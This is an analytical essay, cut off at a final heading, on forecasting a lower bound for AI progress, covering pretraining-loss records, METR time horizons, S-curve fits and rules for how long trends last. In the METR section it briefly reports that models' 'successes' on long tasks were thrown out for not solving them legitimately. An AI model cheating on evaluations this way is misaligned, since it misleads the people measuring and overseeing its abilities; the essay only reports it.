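Scaling laws can support a conditional lower bound on how much loss will fall, if the bound stays close to the range developers have already tested. One such bound is that if a developer trains a new model with ten times the compute of its last one, using methods and data at least as good, the reducible loss will fall by at least 20%.

The law predicts a cut of 30%, so the 20% figure leaves some room for error. The developer would still get the 20% cut even if compute stopped helping altogether once it had grown 4.3-fold. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the law predicts a cut of about 65%, but it could break at many more points along the way, and the uncertainty about E matters much more.

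A scaling law's standard errors describe how well it fits past training runs, so setting a confidence level for the lower bound requires other evidence about the chance of a break just beyond those runs. The lower bound also depends on someone doing the training. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which is consistent with the scaling laws still holding.

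## Did pretraining hit a wall, and what do the companies' loss records show?

In late 2024 many people concluded that pretraining had hit a wall. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic a few days later. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a research conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on.

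The companies' chief executives were more optimistic. OpenAI's Sam Altman posted "there is no wall". Google's Sundar Pichai said that the low-hanging fruit was gone and that progress would get harder, so he was predicting a slowdown rather than a stall. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Outsiders couldn't settle the argument, because the leading companies kept their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI published its figures in November 2026 and Anthropic followed two weeks later.

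### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

Pachocki released losses for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the loss stayed close to 0.91, except for GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.876.

Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026. GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5, which was by then more than a year old. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model 0.732.

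So the people who talked about a wall in 2024 were right that something had stopped at OpenAI. But GPT-4.5 is evidence against a limit on scaling, since OpenAI built a bigger model and got a lower loss. A flat line over time could mean that extra compute no longer helped, or that OpenAI wasn't using much more of it for pretraining. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish these explanations. Raschka thinks pretraining never plateaued but was "boring", and that RL got most of the attention.

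METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the released models' losses. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's uncertainty range for that ratio as roughly 4 to 10. The faster line covers only about nine months.

The slow line also overstates the improvement during the flat period. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the slow line falls over its whole length. The loss then fell by less than 0.01 from GPT-4 to o3, which came out two years later. A fit that started at GPT-4 would therefore give an even larger ratio, but mainly because the divisor would be close to zero.

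### Anthropic's loss since Claude 1

Kaplan answered OpenAI's post by publishing Anthropic's own curve. 机器之心 lists these values, among others:

| Date | Model | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 |
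| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.225 |

These values are about a third of OpenAI's, but Faisal reports from Kaplan's post that the two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. For example, if a token averages four characters, a loss of 0.90 per token equals a loss of 0.225 per character.

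Anthropic's loss was flat for about eight months, across three Sonnet models, while OpenAI's was nearly flat for most of three years. Between Claude 3 Opus and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's loss fell by 15%, and OpenAI's barely changed for nearly all of that time. This difference would be hard to explain if the whole field had run out of data or reached the end of the scaling laws.

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. The rate roughly doubled, which seems milder than the sharp downward turn in 2026 that 机器之心 describes. This comparison probably overstates the speedup somewhat, because the second period starts from a model that Anthropic had announced and ends with one that it hadn't. An internal model from August already had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2.

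Nevertheless, both companies' losses fell by 19% from mid-2024 to November 2026, OpenAI's from 0.904 (GPT-4o) to 0.732 and Anthropic's from 0.279 to 0.225. This could be a coincidence, since the losses were measured on different texts. But it is what one would expect if OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up.

### A backlog of research and compute

The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for an explanation of this kind in *gw's Shortform*. On gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could use the improvements and the extra chips at the same time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from close to the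 time of METR's break.

For the later models, too, OpenAI would have had time for another run, or for several overlapping runs, each larger than the last. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. gw criticizes METR for leaving the possibility of such runs out of its analysis and calls it the null hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim it is definitely true.

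The same mechanism comes up in the debate about limiting AI development. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers what would happen if companies agreed to cap pretraining but kept improving their methods. The unused improvements would pile up, and a company that later dropped the cap could return quickly to something near its old trend. A company that can't get its large training runs to work is in much the same position as one under a cap.

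Some of gw's evidence is weak. The five-to-six-month gap depends on guessing from the labels on OpenAI's chart which model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Brockman also had a product to promote. Unused compute can't be the main explanation at every company, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations and Kaplan credits better methods for most of the recent growth in capability.

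### New methods found with AI's help

A more dramatic possibility is that AI systems had begun to find better ways to pretrain their successors. OpenAI's models were doing original mathematics by 2026, so it's plausible that they were also improving training methods. If so, the fast rate could continue or rise further, because each better model would help build the next.

Pachocki's forecast counts against AI's help to researchers as the main cause of what happened in early 2026. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's post says that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come "as soon as 2027". That would be an odd way to put it if such an avalanche had already produced the break in February 2026. AI's help also seems more likely to build up over many months than to arrive in a single month.

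AI could still have contributed. Engineers who write code and run experiments faster with AI will work through a backlog sooner, so the two explanations overlap. They differ most in what they imply for 2027. Gains from a backlog should shrink once OpenAI has used it up, whereas gains from AI-assisted research should keep coming. The unreleased model's 0.732 shows that the loss was still falling in November, but one more data point isn't enough to tell whether the gains will shrink or continue.

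### Could the break be a measurement artifact?

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. The measurement could have shaped the curve in several ways, which affect different parts of it.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, while GPT-4o uses o200k, which has about twice as many tokens to choose from. A larger vocabulary allows longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token is equivalent to about 0.859 on the old tokenizer, compared with GPT-4's 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, part of the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024 hides real progress.

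The same problem can't easily explain the drop from 0.904 to 0.761 in 2026. To produce that drop with no real improvement, OpenAI would have needed a new tokenizer that split the code into about 19% more tokens, which would make its models slower and more expensive to run on every request.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits, but this matters less because every model was tested on the same text. Unusually difficult files in the sample would raise every model's loss, so the differences between models are much less noisy than the losses. The sample could still be unrepresentative, but random noise is unlikely to lower the loss of one model after another.

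A bigger concern is that the sample is all code. Companies have been training on more code, so newer models could have become better at predicting code but not other text. Ivanov tested a version of this objection on 19 open-weight reasoning models, using web text, code and miscellaneous data that were all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and each tracked the models' ECI scores about equally well. These results are reassuring about using code as a measure in general, but they are weaker evidence about OpenAI's private code, which might resemble OpenAI's training data in ways that no public sample does.

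A base model's loss also depends on how its developer ends the training. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. Kaplan, as reported by 机器之心, points out that a company could change this schedule, or add a second training objective, and get a higher loss without harming the finished model. Kaplan worries that companies might do this to get around a limit, but a change made for innocent reasons would distort a historical record in the same way.

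Measurement problems probably made the curve look flatter than it was before 2025, and they may have exaggerated the later drop. They are unlikely to explain the whole drop, since Anthropic's loss, measured on different text, also fell in 2026. A backlog that OpenAI released in a few months, with some help from AI, fits the evidence best.

### The same forecast, eleven months apart

Suppose a forecaster had used OpenAI's figures up to December 2025 to predict the loss a year later. The latest models were at about 0.90, and METR's slow line falls by 0.022 a year, so the forecast would have been about 0.88. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 a month before the forecast date. The forecast was about 0.12 too high, an error more than three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the largest change in the previous two and a half years. Error bars based on that period would have been far too narrow.

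In November 2026 the same forecaster can choose among three trends. METR's fast line is the most recent. The average since GPT-4, about 0.041 a year, includes both the flat period and the catch-up, so it suits someone who believes in the backlog. The slow line applies if pretraining stalls again.

| Data up to | Assumed fall per year | Forecast one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 0.022 (slow line) | 0.88 |
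| November 2026 | 0.022 (slow line) | 0.74 |
| November 2026 | 0.041 (average since GPT-4) | 0.72 |
| November 2026 | 0.156 (fast line) | 0.61 |

OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" once its models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would reach 0.70 in about five months on the fast line, or about a year and a half at the average pace.

A floor set at half the fast line's pace would be a loss of 0.68 by November 2027. That floor would fail if OpenAI fell back to its average pace since GPT-4. It could also fail because of a deliberate delay, and Anthropic has already postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The slow line's forecast of 0.74 is a much safer floor. OpenAI's unreleased model has already beaten it, so the best model in existence would meet it without any further progress.

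In December 2025, a floor based on the flat trend would have held easily because results were better than the trend implied. But the same method could not be used to predict whether the next surprise would be good or bad. Outsiders also had no warning of the restart and saw the break in the loss about nine months after it happened.

The flat period is more encouraging for anyone who wants to set a lower bound on overall AI capability. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved for more than two years, but most users would not have noticed the slowdown, because its best models still rose from about 129 (GPT-4o) to 155 (GPT-5.2 Pro) on Epoch AI's index.

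This wasn't only luck, because a company can move its researchers and chips to another method when one stops producing gains. Kaplan expects the same shift if companies agree to limit pretraining loss because, in Lorica's summary of the argument, they would have an incentive to get more out of RL. Ivanov's data give a rough idea of how large the gains could be. Among open-weight models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores rose by about 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0.

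Ivanov isn't sure the figure would apply to the leading closed models, especially if pretraining stopped altogether. The open-weight developers could improve their pretraining at the same time, and the data cover 18 months that were unusually good for RL. OpenAI had reasoning models ready in September 2024, just as doubts about pretraining were growing. If RL had arrived two years later, capability might have stalled along with the loss.

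## Would a coming plateau show in the capability trends?

OpenAI's models kept improving on benchmarks while their pretraining loss barely changed, so a lower bound on capability is better based on trends in capability itself than on loss. Ideally, growth would slow before a plateau, which would provide some warning. METR's time horizon is the obvious measure to check for this. It has grown steadily for years, and researchers have disagreed about whether its growth has already begun to slow.

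### METR's trend and its doubling time

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line:

log h = b0 + b1·d

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, b0 is a constant and b1 is the slope. A straight line in log h means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially, with a doubling time of log 2 divided by b1.

The doubling time depends on which models and tasks METR includes. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both sets:

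| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year if they double every 196 days, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that by October 2026, METR's fit for models since 2023 gave a doubling time of 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), or about sevenfold growth a year (fivefold to elevenfold).

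The interval is probably too narrow for forecasting. The figure for models since 2024 lies outside it, and changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, even though the models were mostly the same. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%.

The record is also weakest for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Metavert reports that on tasks of over eight hours, METR's reviewers threw out at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes because the model had not solved the task legitimately. Such cheating inflates the horizon. A shortage of long tasks can hold it down, so that the measurements plateau while the models keep improving. Newsroom America reports that even on the longer tasks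 in METR's November update, growth was still exponential where software can check the answer.

### An S-curve that had already begun to flatten

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data fit a plateau at least as well. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. An S-curve grows exponentially at first, then levels off at a ceiling. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, comes halfway to the ceiling. They dated this point to June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper.

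The S-curve's mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. If the errors were measured in minutes, as their sizes suggest, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential. METR's estimates at the time rose from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 138 for GPT-5 in August, so the S-curve's halfway point was just under two hours and its ceiling just under four.

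Ge and colleagues also built a model to explain why progress had looked exponential for so long:

h = g1·B(d)·(1 + g2·R(d))

B is a model's base ability without reasoning, and R is its reasoning ability, which is zero for models that don't reason. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and g1 and g2 are constants. In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point on November 21, 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on June 6, 2026. On this account, reasoning arrived just as base ability was slowing and kept the total growing. The forecast matches METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

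Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. In the simplified version they prove, though, growth slows each time a component flattens, whereas METR's doubling times have shortened in recent years. The fitted model can allow for this because it adds reasoning as a component only in 2024. But if new components can appear partway through, the forecast depends mostly on whether another will appear, which can't be determined from data on past models. Ge and colleagues agree, and leave the question to specialists.

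### Why minutes and logarithms give different answers

Ge and colleagues call the comparison that produced the gap between 27 and 340 "not fair". They chose the S-curve with the smallest error in minutes, while METR chose the line with the smallest error in logarithms. Ge and colleagues then graded both in minutes.

Fitting a curve to time horizons in minutes rather than to their logarithms changes which models most influence the fit. Suppose a curve predicts twice GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes and is 10% off on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which METR put at 173 minutes. In minutes, the squared errors are 29 and 299, so the miss on the newer model counts ten times as much. In logarithms, the miss on GPT-4 counts about 50 times as much as the other. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models.

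One model could account for the whole result. The exponential's squared errors total about 5,100 across the 15 models, and an error of 71 minutes on one model would produce that total. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 moved by 76 minutes.

The paper's other scores support the same conclusion. Ge and colleagues tried a version of their two-part model in which base ability and reasoning both grow exponentially. With the reasoning term set close to zero, that version becomes METR's curve, so it could have matched that curve's score of about 340. It scored 2,875 because they fitted it to success rates on individual tasks rather than to the horizons. The scores evidently depend on the fitting procedure at least as much as on the shape of the curve.

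Logarithms are the better choice here because METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. An estimate may be off by a factor of two whether the horizon is five minutes or five hours. But a fit in logarithms gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5, which is one reason the line from 2019 rises too slowly to match recent models. When METR fitted an S-curve to its data in 2025, the inflection point was far in the future. Newer data may explain part of the difference, but a method that can put the inflection point either in the past or far in the future is a poor guide to when a plateau will come.

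### What happened to the forecast

The simple S-curve failed almost at once. In December 2025, METR had already estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, at 289 minutes. That was above the curve's ceiling, although the error bars reached down to 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out four days before the paper's date, and METR later estimated its horizon at 12 hours, three times the ceiling. According to Understanding AI, this was twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier.

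The two-part model's forecast held only a little longer. At METR's seven-month doubling time, the time horizon grows from GPT-5's 137 minutes to about 7 hours by July 2026. The model's reasoning term is then about halfway to its ceiling, so the total can only roughly double again, to around 14 hours. By November, the best models could finish tasks that take people about 40 hours.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for calling a plateau too soon. The runners-up are energy forecasters who predicted every year that solar power's growth would level off, and United Nations demographers who kept predicting that falling birth rates would stabilize. Alexander accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but objects to assuming that it will flatten just when someone charts it. He thinks someone who can't model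 the causes of a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has.

The criticism of the curves is fair, but it is a little harsh on Ge and colleagues, who wrote that they did not aim "to establish a rigorous forecast" and called continued exponential growth plausible. They wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. But they also wrote that the data did not support exponential growth even over short periods, and that claim has held up poorly.

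The S-curve would have worked as a lower bound. Anyone who had used it in early 2026 to predict a horizon of at least three and a half hours by the end of the year would have been right. METR's seven-month exponential also turned out too low, but it was higher than the S-curve, so it would have been a better lower bound.

### Why an early S-curve looks like an exponential

The failure of one S-curve doesn't rule out another with a higher ceiling. If K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t0 is the date of the halfway point, an S-curve is:

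S = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Long before t0, the exponential term in the bracket is so large that the 1 hardly matters. The curve is then almost the same as this exponential:

X = K·e^(r(t − t0))

Dividing one by the other gives:

S / X = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t0))) = 1 − S/K

The percentage by which the S-curve falls below the exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below the exponential, and at 20% it is 20% below.

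| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall against the exponential | Growth still to come | Time until halfway, if horizons double every 129 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20-fold | 18 months |
| 20% | 20% | 5-fold | 8.5 months |
| 50% | 50% | 2-fold | none |

METR's error bars are far too wide to show a shortfall of 5% or 20% in a single model's result. The shortfall doesn't reach a factor of two, the size of the error bars, until the halfway point, when only one doubling is left. Averaging results from several models would remove some of the noise, but not the errors the models share from attempting the same tasks.

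METR correctly points out that small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings for an S-curve. If early data can't locate the ceiling, then the absence of any slowing, which METR cites in rejecting the S-curve as a poor fit, is not evidence against a ceiling that is still a few doublings away. The same record is compatible with a ceiling of 80 hours (two working weeks) or 800 hours (twenty working weeks).

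The algebra helps set a floor if any plateau arrives smoothly. A model at 80% of the ceiling would have a time horizon one-fifth of what the earlier trend predicts, and METR would probably notice that gap even with its wide error bars. So if results are still near the trend, the curve is unlikely to be much past halfway to the ceiling. If the best models are exactly halfway now, with a horizon of about 40 hours, the horizon would still grow to about 70 hours within a year.

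That is a low floor, but well above no progress at all. It assumes that progress would slow smoothly. A war, a ban or a sudden loss of funding could stop progress within months, and no earlier measurement would show it. The early growth rate is also uncertain. METR's interval runs from fivefold to elevenfold a year, so a slowdown within that range could go undetected for some time.

### Faster progress since 2024

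So far, the visible breaks in capability trends have been upward. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early part of a record, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated this.

A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Six of the eight curves could only run straight or bend upward, so this was a test for acceleration and would have been a poor way to find the start of a plateau.

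Epoch AI estimates that ECI scores have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Its estimate for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. Starting from o1-mini's 137, two years at 14 points a year gives 165, close to GPT-6 Astra's score of 166. A forecaster who expects reasoning to keep producing gains can base a floor on something near 14 points a year. One who doubts it should start from 6, which would take the best score from 166 to 172 in a year.

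Progress did not speed up on the remaining measure, an index that Epoch AI built from a coding test called WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their RL training on this kind of setting. The index also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change in the trend.

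If the explanation about RL is right, the acceleration is limited to the tasks that companies train for, especially those whose answers software can check. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, although the best recent models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Naam argues that the horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks implied.

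AI progress on work that needs judgment could therefore plateau while the main trend lines kept rising. A lower bound based on those lines should cover only the kinds of task used to produce them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By 2026 there were signs of a second acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd asked whether Claude Mythos Preview had broken away from the faster trend that began in 2024. In November METR published a study of Anthropic, which had given it unusual access to internal evidence. The study found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026).

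The most concrete figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's broader estimate puts the current pace at about 1.3 to 3 times that of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

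Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted the public index scores and found that a one-time jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits them well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by a steeper slope. dprkay thinks the pace may have doubled only recently, after running at about one and a half times the old rate for much of 2026, but says the whole pattern could be noise.

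dprkay raises another possibility that matters for spotting a plateau. People write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers train models in response to benchmarks, so an index built from benchmarks may tend to produce straight lines. If so, it would blur a bend in either direction.

The choice between 1.9 and 1.63 matters less for a lower bound than it seems. A one-time jump gives no reason to expect another, so a cautious forecaster would use the lower slope, 1.63. Even at 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, Anthropic would be progressing faster than in 2024 and most of 2025. This is evidence against a plateau already under way in Anthropic's progress, but it doesn't show that the rest of the industry has sped up or that the new pace will last through 2027.

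### One speed-up for each company

The blogger nostalgebraist instead interprets the record as a single speed-up at each leading company, at different times. The apparent acceleration of the whole field would then be several separate speed-ups combined.

Epoch AI's scores partly fit this. OpenAI's scores rose by only about 2 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then by nearly 14 points in four months with its first reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such break in 2024. They rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

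OpenAI's later scores fit the pattern less well. They rose by about 14 points a year from o1-preview to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then by about 21 a year to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. This looks like a second speed-up, and OpenAI's restart of pretraining in early 2026 could explain it. But the faster rate is based on a few models' scores, each with an error bar of about three points either way, and OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored no higher in July.

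If nostalgebraist is right, we shouldn't expect the pace of progress to keep increasing once every company has had its speed-up, so a lower bound that assumed further acceleration would be too high. A lower bound set at the present pace could still be reasonable if each speed-up permanently increased the rate of progress, but it would be too high if the speed-ups were mostly one-time jumps in capability.

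A lower bound for the industry is also safer than one for a single company, because companies can stall at different times. The best public score can keep rising while one developer is stuck, as long as another moves ahead. From June to December 2024, OpenAI's o1 models raised the best score from 130 to 143, while Anthropic's best model gained about 4 points. The industry bound is no safer if all the companies hit the same obstacle at once, such as a chip shortage or a shared method that stops producing gains.

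## How likely is a break in the trend if we know little about its causes?

Capability trends can't rule out a break in the near future, because a smooth plateau would give little warning and a sudden stop would give none. A forecaster who doesn't trust any account of what drives AI progress can still ask how long trends usually last, or how far technologies usually stray from their trends. Each question has a standard formula, and either formula can be used to set a lower bound on near-term progress.

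### The rule that a trend will last as long again

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old. He saw nothing special about the date of his visit, so he assumed it was equally likely to come at any point in the wall's lifetime. That gave a 50% chance that he was visiting during the middle half of that lifetime, in which case the wall would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), and Ord (2023) recounts the story in *The Lindy Effect*.

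If a trend has already lasted t years, Gott's rule is:

P(lasts at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

If a trend has lasted t years so far and lasts at least s more, its total length is at least t + s, so at most t/(t + s) of it is over today. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime, the probability that the trend lasts at least s more years is also t/(t + s). The trend therefore has a one-half chance of lasting at least another t years. People also call this rule Lindy's law, a name the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot took from an anecdote about comedians' careers.

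This rule underlies Scott Alexander's advice on Astral Codex Ten about trends whose causes nobody can model. Counting from 2019, the AI trend was seven years old. The rule therefore gives it a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. Alexander admits he doesn't know what the distribution behind this figure would mean for AI.

Setting the probability in the rule to 95% and solving for s gives a floor of t/19, or about 4.4 months for a seven-year trend. At 90%, the floor is t/9, or about nine months. In METR's fit to data since 2019, the time horizon grows 3.6-fold a year, so another 4.4 months of the trend would make it about 1.6 times as long, and nine months would make it 2.7 times as long.

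If every break in the trend were a stall, choosing a later date would not raise this lower bound. A 5% chance that progress stops by April 2027 is also a 5% chance that the best models of 2030 are no better than those of April 2027.

### When the trend began, and what counts as a break

The answer depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have started, and AI has several plausible start dates. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Others date the start of the deep learning era to 2012.

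| Trend counted from | Age in years | Chance of a break within two years | Lasts at least (90% confidence) | Lasts at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, deep learning | 14 | 12.5% | 19 months | 9 months |
| 2019, the start of large-scale training | 7 | 22% | 9 months | 4.4 months |
| Late 2022, chatbots | 4 | 33% | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| September 2024, reasoning models | 2.2 | 48% | 3 months | 1.4 months |
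| October 2025, Anthropic's latest speed-up | 1.2 | 63% | 7 weeks | 3 weeks |

The last two dates mark times when progress sped up. If a speed-up ends one trend and begins another, the rule's 48% is the probability of any lasting change in the rate, including another speed-up, rather than the probability of a stall. If half of all breaks were stalls, the 95% floor from the seven-year trend would rise from 4.4 months of progress to about nine.

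Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, extended the formula to take account of past breaks. If a fixed period of t years contained n breaks, then:

P(no break in the next s years) = (1 + s/t)^−(n + 1)

With no past breaks, this is Gott's rule. If we count the arrival of reasoning models as one break since 2019, the chance of another within two years is 40%. If we also count the speed-up of late 2025, the chance rises to 53%.

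Counting stalls makes more sense than counting breaks when setting a floor. Nothing in the capability record since 2019 looks like a stall across the industry, so n is zero and the chance of a stall within two years is 22%. If there has been none since 2012, the chance is 12.5%. A speed-up doesn't restart this count, so the early start dates suit a floor better than the late ones. Someone could object that the older record is irrelevant because today's methods have so little in common with those of 2012, and the rule can't be used to decide whether that is right.

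### Should anyone trust the rule?

*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) gives a record of successful predictions made with the rule. On the day the original paper appeared, Gott predicted with 95% confidence that each of 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows would continue for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it had already run. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the range. *Cats* had run for 3,885 days and ran for 2,663 more. Gott made the same prediction for 313 world leaders and was right about 94% of the time. But the range is extremely wide, stretching from about two months to 273 years for a seven-year trend.

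In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves rejects the reasoning behind the rule. He agrees that half of a random sample of things in progress will be in the first half of their lives, but argues that once you know how old a particular thing is, your forecast should depend on what you know about how long such things last. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves bet that the dog would not live to twice its age and gave Gott odds of two to one, although the rule gives the dog an even chance of living that long. Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

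Gott replies that the rule works for a dog chosen at random, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. Ord shows that both are partly right. If you use the rule on every member of a population in every year of its life, your estimates will be too high exactly as often as they are too low. But for a species whose normal lifespan you know, the estimates will usually be far off.

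Gott's rule applies only if we observe a trend at a random point in its life, and we may not be observing AI progress at such a point. People ask how long the progress will last because it has been unusually fast, and far more people hear about a trend once it is well under way. Gott would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. A forecaster would make a similar mistake by measuring the trend's age from last year's breakthrough because everyone is talking about it.

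Caves accepts the rule when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. AI has at least one, the few months a large training run takes. OpenAI's unreleased model also suggests that the next improvement already exists, so a stall in the next few months is less likely than the rule implies. This is much less useful for judging whether progress will continue until 2028.

Ord shows that a trend's age can be evidence that it will continue, even if nothing about AI progress becomes sturdier with age. Suppose the yearly risk of a break is constant but unknown. Each year without a break is evidence that the risk is low, and if all values up to some maximum were equally plausible at the start, the forecast eventually matches Gott's rule.

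The risk of a break might also rise, since each new generation of models costs more than the last. If the risk rises in proportion to the trend's age, the long-run chance of surviving is the square of what Gott's rule gives. For a seven-year trend, the chance of a break within two years is then 40% instead of 22%. If the risk rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in human old age, Gott's rule fails and is too optimistic. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so a risk that grew with training costs would rise exponentially.

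The rule may instead be too pessimistic. Sevilla and Erdil explain that their formula in effect assumes one break that nobody observed, so it works badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly criticizes Laplace's rule, on which theirs is based, for starting with a 50% chance that an unprecedented event will happen in the first period. The paper recommends basing the starting probability on comparable cases or common sense.

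### A random walk around the trend

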